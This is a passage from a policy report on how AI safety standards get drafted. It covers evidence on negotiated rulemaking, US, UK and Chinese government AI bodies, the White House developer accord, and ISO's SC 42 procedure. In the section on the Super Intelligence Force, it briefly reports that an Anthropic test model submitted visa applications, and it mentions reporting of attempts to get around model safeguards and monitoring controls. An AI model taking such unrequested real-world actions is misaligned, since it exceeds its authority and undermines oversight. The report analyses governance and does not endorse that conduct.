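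Publishing documents without endorsing them, as the IETF does, is a practical way to reduce delay. The IETF once published a proposal for managing network congestion as an experiment, and the ideas later became a candidate standard. An AI standards body could publish a trial cyber test in the same way, and developers could run it before anyone had agreed on the pass mark. But once a regulator refers to the trial version, firms have the same reason to fight over it as over any other standard.

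### How long negotiated rules take

Studies of negotiated rulemaking come closer to comparing a temporary panel with a government office. In ordinary US rulemaking, an agency's staff write a proposed rule, the public comments on it, and the agency issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first convenes a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to draft the proposal together. The committee decides by consensus, which means unanimity unless all members agree to a lower threshold. The agency usually proposes the text the committee agreed on, then takes public comments as it would for any other rule.

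Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both claims. He found 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were still pending, and agencies had abandoned the other 13. The 35 final rules took 835 days on average. The fastest, on the opening of drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528.

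To compare negotiated rulemaking with ordinary rulemaking, Coglianese concentrated on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used negotiation most. Kerwin and Furlong (1992) had already measured how long 150 of the agency's more substantial rules took, and reported that four negotiated rules finished eleven months sooner on average. Coglianese added the agency's other negotiated rules.

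| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| All rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample | 1,108 | 872 |
| The four negotiated rules they measured | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 and three pending rules, if those had finished at the end of 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The eleven-month saving shrinks to about three months when all 12 completed rules are counted, and disappears when the three pending ones are added. Even the three months may come from a difference in method. Coglianese counted from the agency's public announcement of the negotiation, whereas Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that recorded an earlier start. For the four rules that both studies measured, his method gave a figure 131 days shorter than theirs, which is more than the apparent 95-day saving for the 12 rules.

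Philip Harter, a longtime advocate of negotiated rulemaking, replied to Coglianese in 2000. According to Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), he objected that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. Using consistent dates and excluding abandoned cases, Harter calculated that negotiation cut the EPA's rulemaking time by about 32%.

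With only 12 negotiated rules, one or two cases can change the result. The farmworker rule took almost seven years, and its committee never reached full consensus because one party left. Without that rule, the average for the other 11 falls to 876 days, which is 21% below the average for all EPA rules. Another rule, on leaks from chemical equipment, took 1,823 days, partly because Congress amended the governing law during the process. Excluding both rules lowers the average to 781 days, 30% below the EPA average. But the comparison is unfair if it excludes the slowest negotiated rules and keeps all the slow ordinary ones. Coglianese made this point about the equipment rule, since new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

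Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that none of Harter's criticisms undercut the original findings. The Congressional Research Service, in *Negotiated Rulemaking*, notes that although the procedure has had bipartisan support, people have questioned whether it speeds up rulemaking or reduces litigation. The data are too limited to show that it reliably does either.

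The number of days also doesn't show how intensively people worked. Staff may set an ordinary rule aside while they attend to other matters. An early EPA review found that the agency's negotiators devoted far more time to a negotiated rule than managers normally gave to a single rule. A temporary panel on AI would make similar demands on evaluators and civil society experts, who are already in short supply.

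### Who went to court

The claim about lawsuits depended on a widely repeated statistic that outside groups challenged 80% of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced it to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. By his own count, the EPA issued 1,568 rules between 1987 and 1991 and faced 411 cases in the federal appeals courts, a rate of 26%. Negotiators tend to work on more important rules, so he also examined 220 significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste. Opponents had challenged 77 of them, or 35%.

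Litigants had challenged six of the 12 completed negotiated rules. This is good evidence against the promise that negotiation would nearly eliminate lawsuits, but only weak evidence that negotiation causes them. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would occur by luck about one time in five.

According to Freeman and Langbein, Harter answered that none of the challenged rules matched the text the participants had agreed on. He concluded that the lawsuits did not show that consensus had failed. Coglianese replied that outsiders had also challenged rules that the participants found acceptable.

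The EPA's rule on cleaner gasoline illustrates both points. The agency negotiated it with car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups, and one trade report called the result a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had a seat on the committee, and the oil company Texaco both went to court. They objected to a provision under which the EPA would publish data on each refiner's fuel. The agency settled by agreeing to release only part of the data.

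A trade association of fuel hauliers, which had no representative on the committee, also sued because the rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the standard. Venezuela and Brazil then won a case at the World Trade Organization over how the rule treated foreign refiners. The EPA issued a revised rule more than three years after the original.

An AI panel could run into each of these problems. Developers might accept a test but resist publication of their results. Cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model could be given duties they never discussed, and foreign developers could object that the rules favour domestic firms. Adding seats would help with some of this, but a larger committee has more trouble agreeing. A convener can also publish the draft early and ask specifically for comments from people who would have duties under it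 but had no part in writing it.

### Whether the work and the body last

Drafting bodies abandon many of the drafts they start. At the IETF, a draft expires unless its authors revise it within six months. In Simcoe's sample, 933 of the 2,601 drafts expired, and 25 of the 249 working groups never published a document of either kind. The IETF continued regardless. Because a standing body can survive many failed projects, its survival is weak evidence that it produces useful standards.

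The 13 negotiated rulemakings that agencies abandoned, nearly a fifth of the total, are harder to interpret. In some cases the agency never began negotiations, and in others it disbanded the committee or withdrew the rule. The office that convenes a temporary panel makes all of these decisions, so the members cannot continue the work by themselves if that office loses interest.

A method of writing rules can also survive the loss of a body that supported it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advised on administrative procedure, was one of the main institutional supporters of negotiated rulemaking. Congress made the Negotiated Rulemaking Act permanent in 1996, and the conference no longer existed by the time Coglianese published his article a few months later.

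Studies of how long government agencies last have reached very different results. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, about 85%, still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended.

The samples explain much of the difference. Many of the organisations on Kaufman's list had already survived their first years, when a new body is most vulnerable. He also compared only two dates, 1923 and 1973, so he missed any organisation that opened and closed between them. If a government creates 100 bodies, of which 60 close within ten years and 40 last a century, someone who starts counting in the eleventh year will conclude that government bodies almost never close. Lewis counted from each agency's creation, so his figure is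 the better guide for a new AI body.

Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end after political control passed to their opponents. A president can issue a new executive order to close a body created by an earlier one, but closing a body created by statute normally requires Congress to act. Neither study dealt with small expert committees, which have fewer staff and less money to protect them than most agencies.

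Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, a federal advisory committee that the president or an agency sets up ends after two years unless the responsible official renews it. When Congress creates a committee by statute, it can set a different period. The act also requires open meetings and generally covers negotiated rulemaking committees.

The renewal rule removes committees that nobody needs, but it also lets an administration close one by not renewing it. An official can also end a committee before its renewal date, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its advisory boards. A government-chaired AI committee without its own statute therefore cannot promise developers that it will still exist in three years to update a test. If its founders want the test to last, they should name another organisation to keep the documents and take over revisions.

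### Whether participants accept the result

The survey evidence on negotiated rulemaking is more favourable than the evidence on speed. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations from the 1980s. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average overall rating was 2.1, and 79% of the ratings were positive. They then interviewed participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings for comparison.

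In Freeman and Langbein's combined results, people in the negotiations reported learning more, thought the final rule was better and were more satisfied than those in ordinary rulemaking. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person thought the rule had benefited their own organisation. They call this a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that the people who helped to develop a rule found it more acceptable.

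The advantage depended on what participants were asked. Coglianese cites preliminary results from the second round of interviews, in which 85% of participants in negotiations and 76% in ordinary rulemaking said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants may therefore have preferred the negotiated rule without feeling that taking part had been much more worthwhile.

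The sample probably favours negotiation somewhat. Only six of the 101 people in the first round came from a negotiation that had failed to reach consensus. The researchers also dropped the contentious farmworker case because they had trouble locating the participants. Langbein helped conduct the study and then, with research support from the EPA, co-wrote the article recommending wider use of the procedure. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent study with more failed negotiations might find less satisfaction.

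The interviews also give some direct evidence on agenda control. When asked who had determined the issues for negotiation, 44% of respondents named the participants, 28% the statute behind the rule, and 24% the EPA. Most respondents did not think the agency had been the main influence on the agenda, even though it had chosen the members and kept the final decision. This suggests that it had less control than the monopoly Romer and Rosenthal modelled. The statute's share is relevant to AI because a legislature could require a panel to address a question its members would rather avoid, such as publication of test results.

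Participants named other participants as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the EPA. They also reported that nearly 80% of issues ended in a successful negotiation or were settled with objective data or analysis. On technical questions, discussion can therefore do more than produce a compromise between fixed positions. An AI panel could benefit in the same way if developers brought test results to the meetings.

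But business representatives reported having all the information they needed in 70% of their answers, while no environmental representative did. Of those who said information was missing, 31% said someone had it and did not share it. Deciding to take part was difficult for 42% of environmental respondents and 23% of those from business. Developers hold even more of the relevant information about frontier models, so a panel's founding document should give all members access to the same test data, under confidentiality rules where necessary, and provide payment for those who cannot afford to attend.

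Respondents in both procedures most often named the EPA itself and big business as having too much influence. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation may allow partial capture, but no more than ordinary rulemaking does. That is a reason not to prefer government drafting solely to keep industry at a distance. The researchers asked participants for their impressions and did not measure the quality of the rules, so the study does not show that either procedure protected the public well.

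### Acceptance by people outside the room

The legitimacy of an AI safety standard also depends on what people who had no part in drafting it think of it. Participants' opinions are a poor guide to this, because someone who has spent months on a text has a reason to think well of it that the public lacks. Several people Kerwin and Langbein interviewed said that reaching agreement mattered more to them the longer and harder they worked.

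Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, ran a survey experiment on the wider public in four countries. They varied what respondents learned about how an international organisation made decisions and how well it performed, and found that both affected how legitimate people considered it. The experiment covered economic, security and climate organisations, and respondents judged short descriptions rather than bodies whose record they knew. The results suggest that an AI standards body cannot rely on expertise or good results alone if people think it decides unfairly, and that an inclusive process will not make up for a test that fails to detect dangerous models.

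## Government-led AI bodies: what they produced and how long they lasted

The United States, Britain and China have all put public officials in charge of bodies that write or prepare guidance on AI and cyber security. Few of these bodies have written anything precise enough to count as a technical standard, but they are closer precedents for the choice governments now face than the bodies that write internet standards or environmental rules.

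| Body | Founding instrument | Who leads it | Who sets the agenda | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board (US) | Executive order, 2023 | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | Executive order, 2021 | A senior homeland security official | The president and the secretary | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
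| CAISSI, formerly the AI Safety Institute (US) | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | An acting director, who also runs NIST | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Active, but has stopped publishing its reports |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential announcement and charter, 2026 | Director of national intelligence | The president, through the charter | Report due in February 2027 |
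| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government decision, 2023 | A director inside government | The institute, under its ministers | Active |
| TC260 (China) | Decision of the national standards agency, 2002 | Usually a senior internet regulator | The internet regulator and the standards agency | Active |

### Two boards at the homeland security department

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the secretary of homeland security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced it in April 2024, chaired it and chose its 22 original members. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as airline and energy executives, elected officials and civil rights advocates.

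The board's main product was a framework for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, which the department published in November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for instance, should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of the riskier ones. The framework contains no tests or pass marks, so an outsider could not check whether a developer had followed it. Mayorkas got competing chief executives to endorse a shared text in under seven months, but the text was so general that it was probably easy to endorse.

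The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents and recommended changes, much as accident investigators do after plane crashes. It did not write standards either. Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Robert Silvers, a homeland security under secretary, chaired it, with a Google security executive as his deputy.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, from April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. A government official chaired the board, which could neither fine Microsoft nor compel it to give evidence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft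 sells a great deal of software to the US government, which gave it a reason to agree.

Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence entered several federal agencies through a software update. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never produced a SolarWinds report. This may be because other investigators had already studied the hack. But a SolarWinds review would also have covered the government's own failures, and a government official chairing the board has little reason to seek such a review.

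On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The department's AI board had lasted about nine months. Its cyber review board had lasted nearly three years and was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered American telephone networks. The order that created the review board remained in force, but the board had no members to finish the investigation.

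### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Biden's executive order had given NIST much of the work, but the department itself created the institute, so it stayed open when the order was revoked.

The new administration changed its purpose instead. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The original institute was supposed to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside groups together. Lutnick directed CAISI to promote American innovation, look for security flaws in foreign models and resist foreign regulation. He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although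 the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

The change to CAISSI in 2026 meant much less. It followed Trump's order of 29 September, which requires all agencies to use the new term in their non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

Much of the testing work continued under all three names. In August 2024 the original institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists both companies among the centre's current partners, along with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name. The network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's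 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Money has been a constraint throughout. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in industry. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

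The British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. At that rate, the £360 million would last about six years, so the total is not directly comparable with the American annual budget.

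The centre has also struggled to keep a director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Collin Burns had to leave in April 2026 after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director. It is reasonable to object to putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing that developer's models, but a strict rule against former employees would exclude many of the best candidates, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at one of a few companies.

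Control has also moved towards the White House. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

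By then the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The Associated Press described no case of this, but nobody outside government could tell whether it had happened without seeing the reports. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

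### What became of the draft guidance on misuse

The institute's most ambitious text was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use foundation model" was the Biden administration's term for a powerful general-purpose model that someone could also use to cause serious harm. The first draft, from July 2024, set seven objectives, such as anticipating misuse before building a model, protecting the model from theft and measuring the risk before release. It listed practices for each objective and the records a developer could keep as evidence, which made it closer to a checkable standard than anything the homeland security boards wrote.

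Anyone could comment until 9 September 2024. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, supported the draft and called its recommendations useful and actionable. Other commenters wanted it to do more, or to do it more slowly:

- CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the institute to add bias, discrimination and false output to a list that concentrated on weapons, cyber attacks and abusive imagery. It also wanted developers to consult people other than technical experts when they assess risk.
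- GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked for thresholds that tie a model's capabilities to adequate safeguards. It also wanted developers to prepare a "safety case" before release, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
- Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, put quality ahead of speed. They asked the institute to state where the science of measurement was still lacking and to consider whether companies could feasibly comply.

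No committee voted on these requests. The institute's staff wrote the draft and decided which comments to accept, so they had more control over the text than the chair in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who needs a majority. But a developer who disliked the result could ignore it.

NIST published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. It added material on cyber, chemical and biological misuse and on models that anyone can download. Comments closed in March, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST continued the series in January 2026 with a draft of AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models. That draft covers measurement but not the harder question of what a developer must do about a bad result.

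NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, stayed in use, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* advised companies that relied on the framework for those subjects to supplement it. If a company adopts a government text, the government may later change it for reasons unrelated to new evidence.

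The centre's expertise has lasted better than its written guidance. The centre stayed in NIST and kept its access to models and its ability to test them through one change of president and two changes of name. The misuse guidance, which covered what developers should do with test results, stalled within months of the election. Staff departures in 2026 now threaten the expertise too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

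Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the force. Its three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times, are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The force is supposed to consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, but none of them is represented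 among its leaders.

Its report to the president will cover standards for advanced models, cyber security, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, among other subjects, but it does not draft technical standards. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. At the first meeting, the leaders commissioned the president's science advisers to produce a separate study of cyber security, biosecurity and control over models. According to Stan, they discussed no new laws or rules.

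Michael has the most practical assignment, which is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar events. The leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. A reporting system could help whoever drafts standards later by recording which safeguards failed and how.

The force's future depends on the president. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that the charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to another body. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection matters more if developers build their reporting around a system that a later president can end than if the force only gives advice and then closes.

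### The White House accord and its "minimum internal standards"

Clayton and Cairncross also run a working group on the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits, and an independent committee of each company's board that oversees the other three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

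On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the controls that monitor their models.
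- By 31 January 2027, they have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance.

The companies write these standards. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the participating companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The word "internal" suggests that each company will have its own version, though the regular meetings could produce a shared one. Officials set the deadlines, and the White House has published no minimum standard of its own for the companies to meet.

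The order of the dates also weakens the check. Auditors will start up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and the board committees may review compliance on the day the standards take effect. Auditors who start early could help write better standards, but they would then be judging their own advice. The force's report is due 12 days after the companies' deadline, so any recommendations it makes on standards for advanced models will come after six sets of rules already exist. As in the models of agenda control, those rules become the fallback, and officials who want stricter rules will have to persuade companies to change them.

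The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress copied the companies' texts into law, the companies would in effect have drafted the legal duty. If it instead wrote only the four layers into law and had another body define an adequate control, the accord would have served as a trial.

### The UK institute's best-practice plan

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI, but it has a stronger reputation. An article from CEPA, a foreign policy institute in Washington, reports that the British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before the release of GPT-5, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them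 all. It shares much of its method through Inspect, an open-source testing tool. Several other national institutes have chosen to use Inspect, which is a good sign of the British institute's legitimacy.

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it would work with developers on technical practices for frontier AI. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that existing practices have not kept up. The institute wants to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

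The government tried something similar in 2023, when it published a set of emerging safety processes before the Bletchley Park summit. Six companies published their own safety policies in response. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described the processes as a point of reference, not mandatory policy. They encouraged companies to disclose what they were doing, but each company still decided what to do. The 2026 plan has a better chance because the institute can draw on three years of its own tests, but the drafting has barely begun.

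Britain has turned a government text into a formal standard before. Jackson (2025), in *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI*, described a voluntary code of 13 principles for protecting AI systems from attack, such as controlling access to models and monitoring their behaviour. By December 2025 the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI had used the code as one of two foundations for a European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the government would now revise its own code to match. Turning the code into a standard took about ten months, after a long consultation in 2024. After ETSI adopted the text, the text no longer depended on the British government alone.

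This is probably the best precedent for the institute's plan, but the subject was easier. Most organisations already accept that they should control access to their systems. There is much less agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release, and a developer loses more from an unfavourable answer.

The institute's weak point is its access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reported that access returned after 17 days. It is unclear how much access the institute lost in that time. The institute acknowledged that nobody outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but ministers never confirmed a wider interruption, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access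 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Britain could legislate. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that binding rules could follow if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Even with a statute, Britain would have trouble forcing an American company to hand over an unreleased model if the American government objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore suggest that the institute rely less on testing before release and support British testing firms more, for example by helping to define what a certified evaluator must be able to do.

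### TC260: from committee document to national standard

China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) is a permanent, government-controlled committee that writes the country's cyber security standards. The national standards agency created it in 2002, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, directs much of its work. Companies and research institutes join its working groups.

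In August 2023 the regulator and other agencies brought in rules for public generative AI services. Many providers had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch, but the rules did not specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260 filled that gap in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Draft of the basic security requirements for generative AI services |
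| February 2024 | Final committee document, TC260-003 |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard on the same subject |
| April 2025 | Publication of the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 |
| November 2025 | The standard takes effect |

The committee document was ready in under five months. The national standard took another fourteen, during which providers could use the committee document to prepare for registration. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but this makes little difference in practice because a provider that ignores it risks failing to register.

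TC260-003 sets numerical pass marks, which American and British guidance lacks. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

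An outsider with the question bank could check these results, which makes the document a technical standard. It lists 31 risks, starting with political content that the state prohibits, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 such questions acceptably might still be able to break into a power company's network, which is the kind of ability a frontier safety test measures. TC260 addressed misuse and loss of control in a broader AI safety framework in September 2024, but set no comparable pass marks.

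China's practice of issuing a committee document quickly and then developing it into a national standard more slowly would suit frontier AI well, and other countries could copy it. The Chinese record is weak evidence of whether developers think the standard was made properly, because they need the regulator's approval to launch.

### What officials bring, and what they lack

A public body's most distinctive advantage is its access to secret information. The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests. This matters most in tests related to weapons, where the tester has to know which details of a model's answer would help an attacker. A private body can hire former intelligence officers, but it can't easily obtain current intelligence. Tests that use such information are harder to publish, so access to it helps more with testing models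 than with writing standards that outsiders can check.

Officials can also bring competitors together. Mayorkas and Trump both persuaded the heads of rival companies to join the same effort, under administrations with nearly opposite policies on AI. Both efforts produced general texts. Persuading companies to take part is evidently easier than getting them to accept a pass mark, and a short meeting of chief executives is poorly suited to writing one.

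The strongest argument for government leadership is that it can give standards a path into law. TC260's document gained force because a regulator already required assessments, and the British cyber code gained standing through ETSI. An older example is car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crashes cars with test dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press. That agency has a statute behind it and a budget sufficient for the work, so CAISI's condition doesn't prove that government can't do this kind of work.

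Understaffing undermines each of these advantages. An office with too few experts has to borrow them from developers or rely on what developers submit, so it cannot test independently. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in a task as simple as booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but do something harmful along the way, so testers have to examine every step, which takes far more staff time than checking the final result.

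### The chair or the change of government?

The power to dismiss members explains the end of the two homeland security boards better than the presence of an official in the chair. The boards ended after the official's party lost power, which is consistent with Lewis's finding that agencies are more likely to close after a political handover. But the acting secretary's decision of January 2025 covered advisory committees of every kind, including one on aviation security that Congress had required by law and whose members came from airlines, unions and families of bombing victims. Neither the law nor the outside membership protected that committee, which continued to exist on paper, without members.

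A change of government does not always have this effect. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute, which has continued to work under the Labour governments of Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. In October 2026 Burnham's government agreed with Canada to develop compatible AI security standards, according to a statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The incoming British ministers broadly agreed with the institute's purpose, while Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order. A body's chances of surviving a change of government therefore depend on whether the opposition objects to its work. Its founders can partly influence this by seeking support from both parties at the start.

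CAISI's troubles in 2026 came from political officials' direct control over its leadership and output, rather than from the change of administration. Burns's removal, the end of publication and the transfer of staff to the White House all happened under one president, more than a year after the handover. Political control also explains why the SolarWinds review never took place and why political content is prominent in TC260's list of risks. Both causes contributed to the stalling of the misuse guidance. The new administration had different priorities, but a drafting body outside the Commerce Department could have finished the text anyway, as could an institute that had started a year earlier.

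Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would make CAISSI harder to close by establishing it in law, but closure is not what has harmed it so far. To prevent a repeat of 2026, a statute would also have to limit the grounds for removing the director, require the centre to publish its evaluations unless disclosure would help an attacker, and name the organisation that takes over unfinished guidance.

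## Standing independent bodies: the international, European and industry record on AI

A new government can dismiss every member of a public board in a day, as happened at the US Department of Homeland Security in January 2025, but it can't do this to a body whose members are companies or the standards organisations of many countries. Three such bodies have worked on AI long enough to have a record: SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI; JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act; and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. All three have survived, but each has been slow or heavily dependent on the companies that supply its experts, and JTC 21 has been both.

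### How SC 42 makes a standard

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. Its members are countries, represented by national standards bodies such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany, and each country has one vote. Companies, universities and civil society groups take part through their national body, which can appoint their experts to SC 42's working groups, where the experts speak for themselves.

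The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, set out the stages below. "Participating members" are the countries that have committed to vote and contribute.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or partner organisation proposes a project | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and at least five of them offer experts |
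| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The group's convenor finds consensus |
| Committee draft | Countries send comments | Consensus, or two-thirds in favour if there is doubt |
| Enquiry draft | Countries vote for about three months, after time for translation | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
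| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no within eight weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft; the committee can skip this stage if the text needs no technical changes |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | A review at least every five years |

The limit on votes against an enquiry draft can be stricter than the two-thirds rule. If 36 countries vote and all are participating members, 24 votes in favour meet the two-thirds rule, but the 12 votes against exceed the limit of a quarter. The draft therefore needs 27 votes, and any ten countries can block it. As in the nine-member committee, a threshold this high also makes a weak existing standard hard to change.

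Procedure takes up a good part of the 18 to 36 months that a standard normally needs. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, gives the dates for a standard on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. ISO registered the enquiry draft on 17 September 2025. Translation took until 18 November, when a three-month ballot was due to open. The finished draft would therefore spend five months in translation and balloting, and the working group would still have to deal with countries' comments.

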